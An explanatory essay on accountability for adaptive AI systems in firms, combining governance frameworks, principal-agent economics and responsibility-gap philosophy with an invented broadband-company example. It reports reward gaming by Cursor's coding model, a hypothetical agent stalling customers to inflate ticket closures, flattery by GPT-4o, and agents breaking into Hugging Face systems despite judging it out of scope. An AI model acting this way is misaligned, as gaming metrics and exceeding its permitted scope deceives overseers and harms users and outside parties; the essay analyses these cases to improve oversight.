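# Accountability for what AI systems do to an organisation: who sets objectives, owns memory, changes rewards and can stop the system

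## What accountability means for a system that learns

Accountability for AI systems in an organisation concerns who must answer, and to whom, when the software does something the organisation did not want. A much-quoted page attributed to a 1979 internal IBM training course contains the words "A computer can never be held accountable" and the conclusion that a computer "must never make a management decision". Its origin is uncertain. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017. IBM's archivists could not find the original, and its owner reported that a flood had destroyed it in 2019.

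The line rules out one party as accountable but does not identify who is. It also treats a decision as a single event, which a manager either keeps or hands over. When software adjusts itself to feedback, nobody may have chosen the behaviour that did the damage. Someone chose an aim, someone else chose how to measure it, and training produced the behaviour. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, opens with the 1979 line and then lists IT teams, executives, model builders and device manufacturers as candidates for blame. It quotes the consultant Guy Pearce's warning that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

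### The learning loop

An adaptive system is software whose behaviour changes after deployment, because it learns from feedback, because engineers retrain it often, or because it keeps a memory. The process is a loop that starts from an objective, which is what the organisation wants the system to achieve in business terms, such as good service. Software cannot measure good service, so somebody picks a proxy that it can measure, such as the time an enquiry takes. A reward function turns the proxy into a numerical score. The system then acts and receives feedback, such as clicks, complaints or completed tasks. Some of this feedback passes into memory, which is whatever the system carries from one task to the next, such as stored notes, records, logs, or the trained weights (the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds). An update then changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour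 becomes more frequent, and the loop starts again. Whether the update also serves the objective depends on how closely the score tracks it.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast version of this loop. Composer is a model that writes and edits code in the programming tool Cursor, and RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Cursor records how users react to the model's work. The team condenses billions of tokens (word fragments) into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in a day. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both figures are only proxies for the quality of the model's work. For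 example, an edit that stays in the code is some evidence that it was good, but users also leave poor code in place.

The model twice learned to improve its score in ways the engineers did not intend. The team had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples did not lower its score. The engineers then began to score invalid commands as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The engineers saw the rate of edits falling and rewrote the reward function.

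Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to sustain, because real users object to them, whereas a simulated benchmark would only record a higher score. They add that the reward must capture what users want. The second trick suggests how important this condition is. Engineers who were watching the edit rate and had the right to change the formula made the correction. Jackson and colleagues also expect users to give feedback less often as models take on longer tasks, though each judgement should then be clearer.

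### Four powers, often in different hands

People can intervene in the loop at four points. Setting the objective means deciding what the system is for and which aim takes priority when two conflict. Controlling the memory means deciding what the system stores, for how long, who may read or delete it, and what goes back into training. Changing the reward function means altering what the system is rewarded for and how much. Stopping the system can mean switching it off, taking some tasks away from it, or restoring an earlier version.

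Cursor trained its model, wrote the reward and released the updates itself. A firm that buys its system from a vendor is in a different position. Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent for customer service. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, often without approval of each step. According to Fin's own account of its engine, the client supplies the policies and the knowledge base, while the vendor trains the model on data from Fin's live use. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Intercom had built its reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. The client therefore writes the rules of service, and the vendor decides what counts as success in training. When Intercom replaced another developer's model at the core of Fin with its own, one large gaming client's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. Another model change by the vendor could also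 make the client's service worse.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Having power over a system is different from being accountable for it. The standard definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He describes it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The forum can then question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

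Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some think explaining and debating are enough, but Bovens argues that without this possibility there is only "non-committal provision of information". The forum need never act on it. He avoids the word "sanctions" because ombudsmen often have no power to punish but still obtain redress, and because a forum may also reward.

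Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his account also applies to a company, where an engineer answers to a manager, the manager to an executive and the executive to the board. He treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publishing a model's error rates does not give anyone the right to question the firm. Control is broader than accountability, since orders, budgets and incentives direct conduct without requiring anyone to justify anything. The four powers are forms of control, so a person can hold one without facing a forum, or face a forum without having held any. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) also separates accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism, such as an arrangement that lets someone question a company's engineers. A company that calls itself accountable in its annual report is usually claiming the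 virtue.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise, which depends on what that person did, knew and could control. A person can cause an outcome without deserving either. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two strangers meet on a bus and later marry because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody calls him to account for it. People can also be called to account for something that was not their fault, as when an executive has to explain a subordinate's mistake that the executive could not have foreseen. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and it may also fall on someone who was not at fault. Some philosophers argue that a learning system can cause harm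 for which no person is morally responsible, which they call a responsibility gap. Even if they are right, a firm can still appoint someone to answer for the system, and a court may make the firm pay.

Cranefield and Oren think that software itself could take part as the actor, and they illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. When a delivery robot arrives hours late, the human operator asks why. The robot reports its route, the obstacle it met, and the rule that kept it from requesting a fresh aerial map. The operator then changes the rule for all the robots. The robot informs and answers questions, which is more than the IBM line might suggest. Consequences are harder to apply, because the robot "faces" a new rule that a person has to write. Later, several drones fail, and a supervisor's questioning leads back to the human operator, who had postponed their maintenance without asking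 a technician.

### Who does what in a firm

A company's board sets its direction, decides how much risk it will accept and delegates the rest to executives, who turn that direction into objectives and budgets. Product owners, the managers in charge of a piece of software, turn an objective into requirements and often choose the proxy for it. Engineers build the system, write the reward function and run the updates. Risk and compliance staff advise on what could go wrong or break the law, monitor the work and challenge it. Internal auditors check whether these arrangements work, and report to the board.

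The three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the usual way to divide these roles. Management and operational staff form the first line, which owns the risks and runs the controls. Risk and compliance specialists form the second, and internal audit the third. The institute introduced the model in 2013 as three lines of "defense", dropped that word from the title in 2020, and, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, reissued the model on July 8, 2026 with boards as its main audience. Mims (2026) notes in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had already recommended the model to AI companies because it was often unclear whether researchers, engineers or governance staff were accountable for risk.

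The boundaries between the three lines are less firm than the numbering implies. Marks objects in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026) that the new second line, with its "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", includes almost anybody. Information security staff, for example, both advise on controls and run them. His objection applies even more strongly to an adaptive system, because a risk officer who must approve every change to a reward function is both challenging the engineers and operating a control. The IIA concedes in the 2020 version of the model that the second line is never fully independent of management. It holds internal audit to a stricter standard, under which auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions. If a firm gives its auditors the power to stop a system, it therefore cannot treat their opinion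 of how staff use that power as independent.

The three lines assign roles to functions, whereas a RACI chart assigns them to people, task by task. RACI stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. One or more responsible people do the work, and one accountable person has what Cranefield and Oren, quoting a management text, call "yes or no authority" over it. Those consulted give advice beforehand, and those informed are simply told. "Accountable" is narrower here than in Bovens, because the chart names an actor but no forum. Practice can also depart from the chart. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an opinion piece, gives the hypothetical case of recruiters who let a model rank candidates for convenience and in time stop questioning its ranking. It advises naming the people who own the outcome, the model risk, the data quality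 and the response to incidents, and the person who can pause the system.

### An invented example: the ticket agent at Northmoor

Northmoor is an imaginary broadband company with an AI agent that answers customers' messages. Each problem becomes a ticket, which stays open until a person or a system closes it. Margaret Dunne, the executive in charge of customer operations, set the objective of solving customers' problems at lower cost. Piotr Wolski, an engineer, wrote the reward function, which gives the agent one point if a ticket closes without help from staff and takes that point away if the customer reopens it within seven days. The vendor, Larkfield, supplies the model, stores the conversations and retrains the agent every week. Farah Siddiqui, the risk officer, reviews the agent each quarter and may recommend a pause.

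Suppose 100 tickets arrive and the agent can solve 70 of them. If it passes the other 30 to staff, it scores 70. If it instead keeps asking those 30 customers for more details, perhaps 10 insist on reaching an employee and 20 give up. Northmoor's software closes any ticket after three days of silence, so the score rises to 90, although the agent has solved the same 70 problems. A customer who gives up and later phones gets a new ticket, so the deduction never applies. Weekly retraining makes the stalling more common, and Dunne sees closures rise while customers leave.

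| Power | Who holds it | How each could point to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Dunne, within the board's strategy | Dunne says she asked for solved problems; Wolski says her targets counted closed tickets |
| Controlling the memory | Wolski chooses the settings; Larkfield stores the records and by default deletes them after 90 days | Larkfield cites Wolski's settings; Wolski cites Larkfield's default |
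| Changing the reward function | Wolski writes the formula; Larkfield can add scoring of its own in training | Wolski says his formula never changed; Larkfield says it trained on the client's formula |
| Stopping the system | Dunne can order a halt; Wolski can send tickets to staff; Larkfield can restore an old version | Wolski says he was waiting for an order; Dunne says he never told her of a fault |

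The power to stop the system is the most scattered. Siddiqui notices a rise in complaints and recommends a pause. Dunne asks Wolski whether the agent is working, and he replies, truthfully, that closures have never been higher, so she lets it run. Economists would say Dunne has formal authority (the right to decide), but Wolski has much of the real authority (effective control) because she relies on his figures.

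A RACI chart would settle part of this. For changes to the reward function, it might make Wolski responsible and Dunne accountable, with Siddiqui consulted and the board informed. Dunne could then no longer say that the choice was Wolski's, but she might still approve a formula without understanding its effects. Larkfield, the vendor, would not appear on the chart unless the contract gave it a role. If Northmoor has no contractual right to question Larkfield about the system's training, then Larkfield is not accountable to Northmoor for that training under Bovens's definition, however much of the reward it controls.

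Northmoor's board, acting as the forum, would still have to choose whom to hold to account. Bovens describes four strategies for cases where many people in an organisation contributed. The forum can hold the organisation itself to account, or start at the top and let each level question the one below. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which he thinks is morally defensible only in special cases such as small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which he considers the fairest. This requires evidence of who changed what and when. At Northmoor, that evidence includes the conversations in which the stalling began. With a 90-day limit on keeping conversations and a quarterly review, Larkfield may be deleting the earliest of them when Siddiqui starts reading.

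## Economic theory: how a met target can harm the firm

Firms had trouble with targets like Northmoor's long before they used software to answer customers. The best-known account is *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), first published in 1975. In it, the management scholar Steven Kerr argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, often to the near exclusion of everything else. One of his cases is the health claims division of a large American insurance company, which wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders who were underpaid complained, but those who were overpaid usually kept quiet. Writing to a doctor about an ambiguous claim also made it harder to meet the firm's standard of paying within two days. New employees soon learned an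 informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The division took silence as a sign of accuracy, much as Northmoor's software closes a ticket after three days without a reply.

Kerr puts much of the blame on two habits of managers. They look for simple, quantifiable standards, which work only where a job is highly predictable, and they reward the visible parts of a job more than the hidden ones. He also suspects hypocrisy in some cases, because the person who sets the reward may be getting the behaviour they wanted. If Dunne knew what her targets counted, her statement that she had asked for solved problems is weak evidence of what she wanted.

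Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that the mismatch can be sensible. Organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, so they may deliberately reward one and hope for the other. This depends on staff who will do unrewarded work, and Kerr accepts that such people exist. A board would therefore have to ask whether the designer knew of the gap between reward and aim and had a reason for it, since the gap alone does not prove a mistake.

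### Jobs with several tasks

Economists study these problems as relations between a principal, such as an employer, and an agent, such as a worker. In older models, the agent had a single task, so a stronger incentive produced more work. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled several tasks that compete for the agent's attention. They discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her students answers to a state test to improve her rating.

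One of their results concerns a contractor remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The contractor does not mind working up to a certain number of hours, so he will work them for a fixed fee and has no reason to refuse if the homeowner asks him to spend some of them on care. If the contract adds a bonus for finishing on time, only the hours he spends on speed earn him more, so he spends them all on speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is easy to measure.

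This extreme result holds only when the tasks are perfect substitutes, so that an hour spent on one is an hour less for the other. When work on one task makes another easier, a bonus for the measurable task can help both. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares such links between tasks to the way different qualities of an AI system's output depend on each other.

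Pay in real firms broadly fits the theory. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive. A franchisee owns the outlet's long-term value and so has a reason to protect it, but a bonus could lead a hired manager to neglect it. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car-dealership managers. The firms appeared to choose the best measure available, judged by risk, distortion and ease of manipulation, and to balance it with other measures.

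A principal can also restrict what the agent may do instead of changing its pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom expect more restrictions where performance is hard to measure, so they predict that a salaried official will have less freedom to do personal business at work than a salesperson on commission. At Northmoor, the equivalent would be a rule that the agent may not treat a customer's silence as a reason to close a ticket.

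Their model also assigns each task to one worker, and puts the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. This gives some support to the single "accountable" person on a RACI chart, though because of incentives rather than who should answer to a board. By contrast, Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, finds that when the distortion between tasks is severe, a firm may do better to reward several workers for a joint result, and even to share the poorly measured tasks among them.

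### How hard to push on an imperfect metric

The economist George Baker judged metrics by two properties, distortion and risk, in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002). Distortion is the more useful here, and Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) gives a version of the model simple enough to work through by hand.

A worker divides effort between two activities, in amounts a = (a₁, a₂). The vector f contains the value to the firm of one unit of each activity, so the firm's total value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The vector g contains the amount that one unit of each activity adds to the metric, so the metric equals g·a. The worker's disutility from effort is ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of an activity is more tiring than the last. The firm pays a salary plus b for every point on the metric, where b is the strength of the incentive.

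The worker chooses a to maximise b(g·a) − ½|a|², which gives a = bg. For a given b, effort is therefore proportional to the metric's weights, g, and does not depend on f. The surplus, which is the firm's value minus the cost of effort, is then b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², and it is largest when b = f·g / |g|².

Suppose Northmoor still had a human employee answering its customers and paid her for each ticket that closed. She divides her effort between chasing customers for replies and repairing faults. Chasing has some value, because some customers forget to answer, but repair is worth three times as much, so f = (1, 3). Chasing closes tickets three times as fast, so g = (3, 1). Then f·g = 6 and |g|² = 10, so the best incentive strength is 6/10 = 0.6.

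| Incentive strength b | Chasing, repair | Metric | Value to the firm | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3, 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6, 2 | 20 | 12 | 20 | −8 |
| None; Northmoor directs her effort itself | 1, 3 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

As b rises from 0.6 to 2, the metric more than triples and the surplus turns into a loss. The employee works very hard, mostly at chasing, and Northmoor has to pay her enough to compensate for that effort. The last row shows what Northmoor would choose if it could observe and direct her effort. The metric would again be 6, but the surplus would be 5 instead of 1.8. Dunne could not tell these two cases apart by looking at closures.

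Now suppose chasing annoys customers so much that some leave, and f becomes (−2, 3). Then f·g = −3, and any positive b loses value. At b = 1 the employee behaves exactly as before and the metric is still 10, but the surplus is −8. Lowering b reduces the damage, but only changing g can make the incentive useful. Northmoor could, for example, subtract a point when a customer phones again about the same fault. In terms of the four powers, Dunne's objective should express f, while Wolski's reward function determines g.

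Gibbons warns against choosing a metric because it has correlated with value in the past. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet a bonus for earnings encourages managers to neglect the long term. At Northmoor, closures and customer satisfaction might both improve in months with few faults, but that correlation would not show what happens when someone starts rewarding closures. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a working paper on managers' incentives, argues that adding a bonus for the poorly measured activity would increase gaming, and that firms can reduce the bias through their choice of manager.

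### Who decides when one person has the information

Dunne has the right to approve the reward function, but Wolski understands it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models this kind of relationship. A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best, and they succeed with probabilities E and e respectively. A superior who succeeds picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves his proposal, because a project she picked blindly could be worse. If neither succeeds, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore makes the actual choice with probability (1 − E)e.

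Suppose the projects are possible reward functions, with E = 0.2 and e = 0.8. Dunne makes an informed choice in 20 cases out of 100. Wolski decides in 64, because (1 − E) × e = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and in the remaining 16 nobody changes anything. Dunne signs every change, so her signature alone does not show whose judgement lay behind it. If the board questions only Dunne, it will often be questioning someone who cannot explain the choice.

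Dunne could learn more about reward functions, but in the model a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to investigate. Suppose, for illustration, that e = 1 − E, so that when Dunne raises E to 0.5, Wolski's e falls to 0.5. Let her preferred formula be worth 1 to her. If Wolski's preferred formula is worth 0.9 to her on average, the expected value falls from 0.776 to 0.725, before counting her time. If his is worth only 0.5, the expected value rises from 0.52 to 0.625. She gains from studying the formula when her aims and Wolski's differ enough, for instance because he prefers rewards that are easy to compute.

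Wolski may also have reasons not to help her. In the model, a subordinate gains from making his superior's investigation easier only if her preferred project would give him, on average, more than a share e (80% if e = 0.8) of the benefit he gets from his own. Kerr makes the related point that bosses hope employees will report bad news early but often reward them for good news.

Aghion and Tirole expect subordinates to gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or has to decide quickly. Both conditions are likely if Dunne oversees many systems and this one changes every week. Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate needs no prior approval, but the superior can later stop a project at a cost. The superior then stops it only when the gain exceeds that cost. If Northmoor has dismissed the staff who used to answer customers, halting the agent is expensive,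 so Dunne will rationally tolerate more harm before she stops it.

### What the reward leaves out

Even a well-informed executive can only approve a formula for the situations that someone has thought of. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some facts. Reward functions have similar gaps. A system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around targets that gave points and never finished the race. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete contract for a language model would need a suitable reward for every pair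 of input and output, which is infeasible.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think people cope with these gaps because law and custom fill them. They imagine a worker who earns a fee for each box she carries across a room. If a vase stands in her way, she walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases, because she expects to lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. But people do not always respect the unwritten terms. Gibbons repeats the example of Sears, whose mechanics earned commission on repairs and misled customers into paying for unnecessary ones, until the company abolished the scheme in 1992.

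Someone has to decide what happens when the contract does not cover a case. A standard result in economics is that this right should go to the party whose unwritten decisions have the larger effect on joint profit. The result applies to owners, who receive the profits and bear the losses from what they decide. Northmoor cannot specify Larkfield's training choices in advance, but that would not be enough reason to give Larkfield the right if it earned a fee for every closed ticket. Larkfield could then decide those cases in its own favour while Northmoor lost the customers. In that case, Northmoor should keep the decision or make Larkfield share the losses.

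Firms may also leave a gap in a contract on purpose and fill it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the AI equivalent planned iteration on rewards. It requires somebody to fill the gap in time. At Northmoor, the system goes through about thirteen weekly rounds of training between Siddiqui's quarterly reviews. If nobody has decided by the next review how it should treat a customer who gives up, it will already have been trained to favour closing the ticket.

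### Acemoglu on narrow metrics

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) similarly argues that the leading AI companies train models to score highly on imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, simple task completion and benchmarks. He calls the result "distorted intelligence", and its symptoms include cheating, overconfidence and flattery. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, flattered users in 2025 when the company added their thumbs-up ratings to the model's reward. Acemoglu also asks whose objectives a model should serve, since the interests of AI executives differ from those of workers. In Baker's terms, two groups can disagree about f even if the metric measures one group's f perfectly.

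Acemoglu's main evidence is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning log that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The impossible task fits his explanation, but a theory of metrics does not explain why the agent would imitate its peers. He also suspects that retraining a whole model for one task after another distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he says it is impossible to know for sure.

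He recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models that work only in clearly defined domains. Baker's model supports metrics that are hard to game, but not simplicity for its own sake, because a count of closed tickets is simple but easy to game. The case for narrow domains is stronger, because a system that does fewer kinds of work has fewer unmeasured tasks to neglect.

### Which results hold for software

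Most of these models describe people who respond to pay. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that incentives come from contracts in a firm, but from a reward function for an AI agent. Software does not get tired, earn a wage or worry about an uncertain income. Results that depend on these traits need a new argument before they can be applied to software, and some of them do not hold.

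The shift of effort towards measured tasks does carry over to AI systems. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the cost of effort with a fixed computing budget. Each quality of the system's work has a true value w and, if the evaluation covers it, a reward r. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the score, rather than what the designer values, drives behaviour. The system then acts as if an evaluated quality had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unevaluated one had only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang prove that, under these assumptions, unevaluated qualities never get more than their ideal share of computing and the overall result is worse than the ideal.

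Suppose Northmoor's agent has 10 units of computing per ticket to divide between closing the ticket and solving the problem. Northmoor values both equally, and the quality of each rises with the square root of the computing it gets, so the best split is 5 and 5. But the score covers only closure. With w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the weights are 1 for closing and 0.5 for solving. The agent divides its computing in proportion to the squares of these weights, so 8 units go to closing and 2 to solving. This happens even if the agent has no desire for a bonus. Cursor's coding model shifted similarly when it learned to ask questions instead of making edits that might lower its score.

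Baker's numbers change more, because in the example with f = (1, 3) the loss at b = 2 came entirely from the employee's effort. If computing were free, the value of the same work would rise from 6 to 12 as b went from 1 to 2. There would still be a loss if the activities competed for a limited budget, which Gibbons's version rules out, or if the rewarded activity did harm. With f = (−2, 3), for example, the value falls from −3 to −6 however cheap the computing is. In that harmful case, software may do more damage than a person, since fatigue limits how much of the rewarded activity an employee will do.

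The incentive strength b also needs a new meaning. Doubling every reward may not change a system's behaviour, because the same behaviour still scores highest. The closest equivalent to b is how far training pushes the system towards higher scores. Engineers control this by adjusting the amount of training and the penalties for departing from an earlier version of the system.

A fixed wage has no exact equivalent either. It works for Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor because he will do some work anyway and will divide it as instructed. A system that has learned nothing will not do useful work without a reward. A language model that already follows instructions may do useful work without one, so Northmoor could report closures to Dunne but leave them out of training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield likewise suggest that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome unrewarded if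 they cannot reward other important ones.

Wang and Huang expect the problem to grow as agents receive more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to evaluate and 20 tools create at least 210. Few firms will increase their spending on evaluation that quickly. But a count of qualities treats trivial and important ones alike, and Wang and Huang concede that work on measured qualities can also improve related unmeasured ones. They also argue that one overall score would not solve the problem, since it gives the system only a single dimension of feedback. In Baker's model, however, one number is enough if g equals f, though it is difficult to find a number that meets this condition.

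The results about authority mostly still apply, because Dunne and Wolski are people. The exception is the loss of initiative. Wolski may investigate less if Dunne keeps overruling him, but reading an agent's logs does not discourage the agent in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield speculate that a more strategic system might withhold information from its overseers.

Unwritten rules constrain software less than they constrain people, because dismissal and shame do not deter a program. A person has to turn the rule into a reward, an instruction or a restriction. A modern language model may have learned the rule from human writing, but that does not ensure the model will follow it. In the Hugging Face log, the attack was correctly described as out of scope, but it still went ahead.

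Software is easier to manage than people in one respect, because engineers can inspect a reward function and estimate what it encourages before release, whereas an employer cannot read an employee's motives. Wang and Huang propose calculating an index for each quality, its effective weight divided by its true value, and looking for low results. They treat 1 as the dividing line between too much and too little effort, which is a mistake when activities share a budget. In the Northmoor example, closing has an index of 1 and still receives 8 units instead of 5. The index is more useful for comparing qualities with each other, though it covers only those that somebody has thought to list.

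This makes it harder for an engineer to claim that nobody could have foreseen the distortion. Wolski could have seen from his own formula that a customer who gave up counted as a success.

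## Philosophical theory: who is responsible when many people contribute

Wolski's formula was only one cause of the stalling at Northmoor. Dunne's targets, Larkfield's retraining and the three-day closing rule contributed too, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, but the argument applies equally to companies:

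- A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if that person's act or omission helped to cause it, and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.
- In a large organisation, many people contribute to a decision in different ways, so each can point to the others, to what they did not know, or to a lack of choice.
- It is therefore difficult, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the outcome.

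Thompson rejects the usual responses of blaming whoever was in charge or blaming the organisation as a whole, but he thinks individuals can still be responsible because many of their excuses fail. One such excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". He points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that if this excuses one person, it also excuses each possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. To be responsible for a subordinate's mistake, an executive need only have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. Dunne would struggle to plead ignorance on this standard, since targets have caused this kind of trouble for decades. Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), also think philosophers have been too quick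 to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

Blaming individuals often leaves part of the harm unaccounted for, because the harm can be far greater than any one person's fault. Thompson proposes appointing particular people to oversee the organisation's structure and recommend changes, so that it is clear whom to blame if they neglect this. These people need to be both independent and knowledgeable, which is difficult because the best information often comes from friends inside the organisation. At Northmoor, Siddiqui is more independent than Wolski but less knowledgeable.

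Thompson still wants investigators to examine individual conduct. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the political reason, but thinks a report that leaves out individuals is a poor guide for later officials.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It could arise even if one person built a machine and one person ran it. He imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns from the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses a meeting at great cost to her firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the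 optimum in the long run, but could not have predicted this delay. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.
- A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
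- People who cannot predict what a machine will do in a particular case do not have enough control to be responsible for it.
- Therefore nobody is responsible when such a machine causes harm in this way.

Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and that society will not give up such machines. In his view, statistics do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a failure in any particular lift.

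Now suppose someone deployed the machine knowing that it was unpredictable. Responsibility may still require control, but the premise linking prediction to control fails, because this person knew that the machine might do harm nobody could specify in advance and was free to leave it switched off. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He calls that "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

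The break-in at Hugging Face is a recent example. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that the company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agent over several days, and that no person had directed each step. But OpenAI had told the system to attempt advanced exploits, made it less likely to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. People therefore chose the conditions that made an attack possible. How much blame they deserve depends partly on how likely an escape seemed at the time.

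### Critics of the gap

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the fullest version of this reply. In its example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Himmelreich says a person controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur in any of them without the order. By this definition, the commander did not control whether the drone bombed those soldiers, but did control whether people in the region faced a risk of wrongful attack. Likewise, Dunne cannot control which customers the agent stalls, but she can control whether Northmoor exposes its customers to the risk of being stalled.

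Himmelreich limits his claim to cases where the commander could have avoided the risk by not deploying the weapon. If Northmoor has already dismissed the staff who answered customers, switching off the agent would harm customers too, so Dunne has less control over the total risk than before the launch. Himmelreich also sets aside the question of what the commander knew. Someone who takes a reasonable risk that turns out badly may have to explain it without deserving blame.

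Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that last possibility but deny that it leaves a responsibility gap. They argue that nobody is to blame for some harms, and that designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is machines that carry a morally unacceptable level of risk. A board can therefore ask a more practical question, namely who accepted the risk and on what evidence, even if nobody can explain a particular output.

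In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies the gap for another reason. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of technology. People do adapt their practices, but finding someone or something to hold responsible does not show that the choice is fair.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about such gaps to explain when they occur and why they would matter. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about words, since Königs could say that nobody is responsible in some cases without calling them gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) welcomes some responsibility gaps, because a machine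 can relieve people of the burden of choosing when every option is terrible. Few of Northmoor's tickets involve that kind of choice.

A better answer to Königs is that responsibility can be missing even when there is somebody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who understands their own part well enough to explain it, nobody who can give the public an account, or nobody who recognises a duty to prevent the harm. If Northmoor's board blames only Dunne, who cannot explain the formula she approved, it still does not know what to repair.

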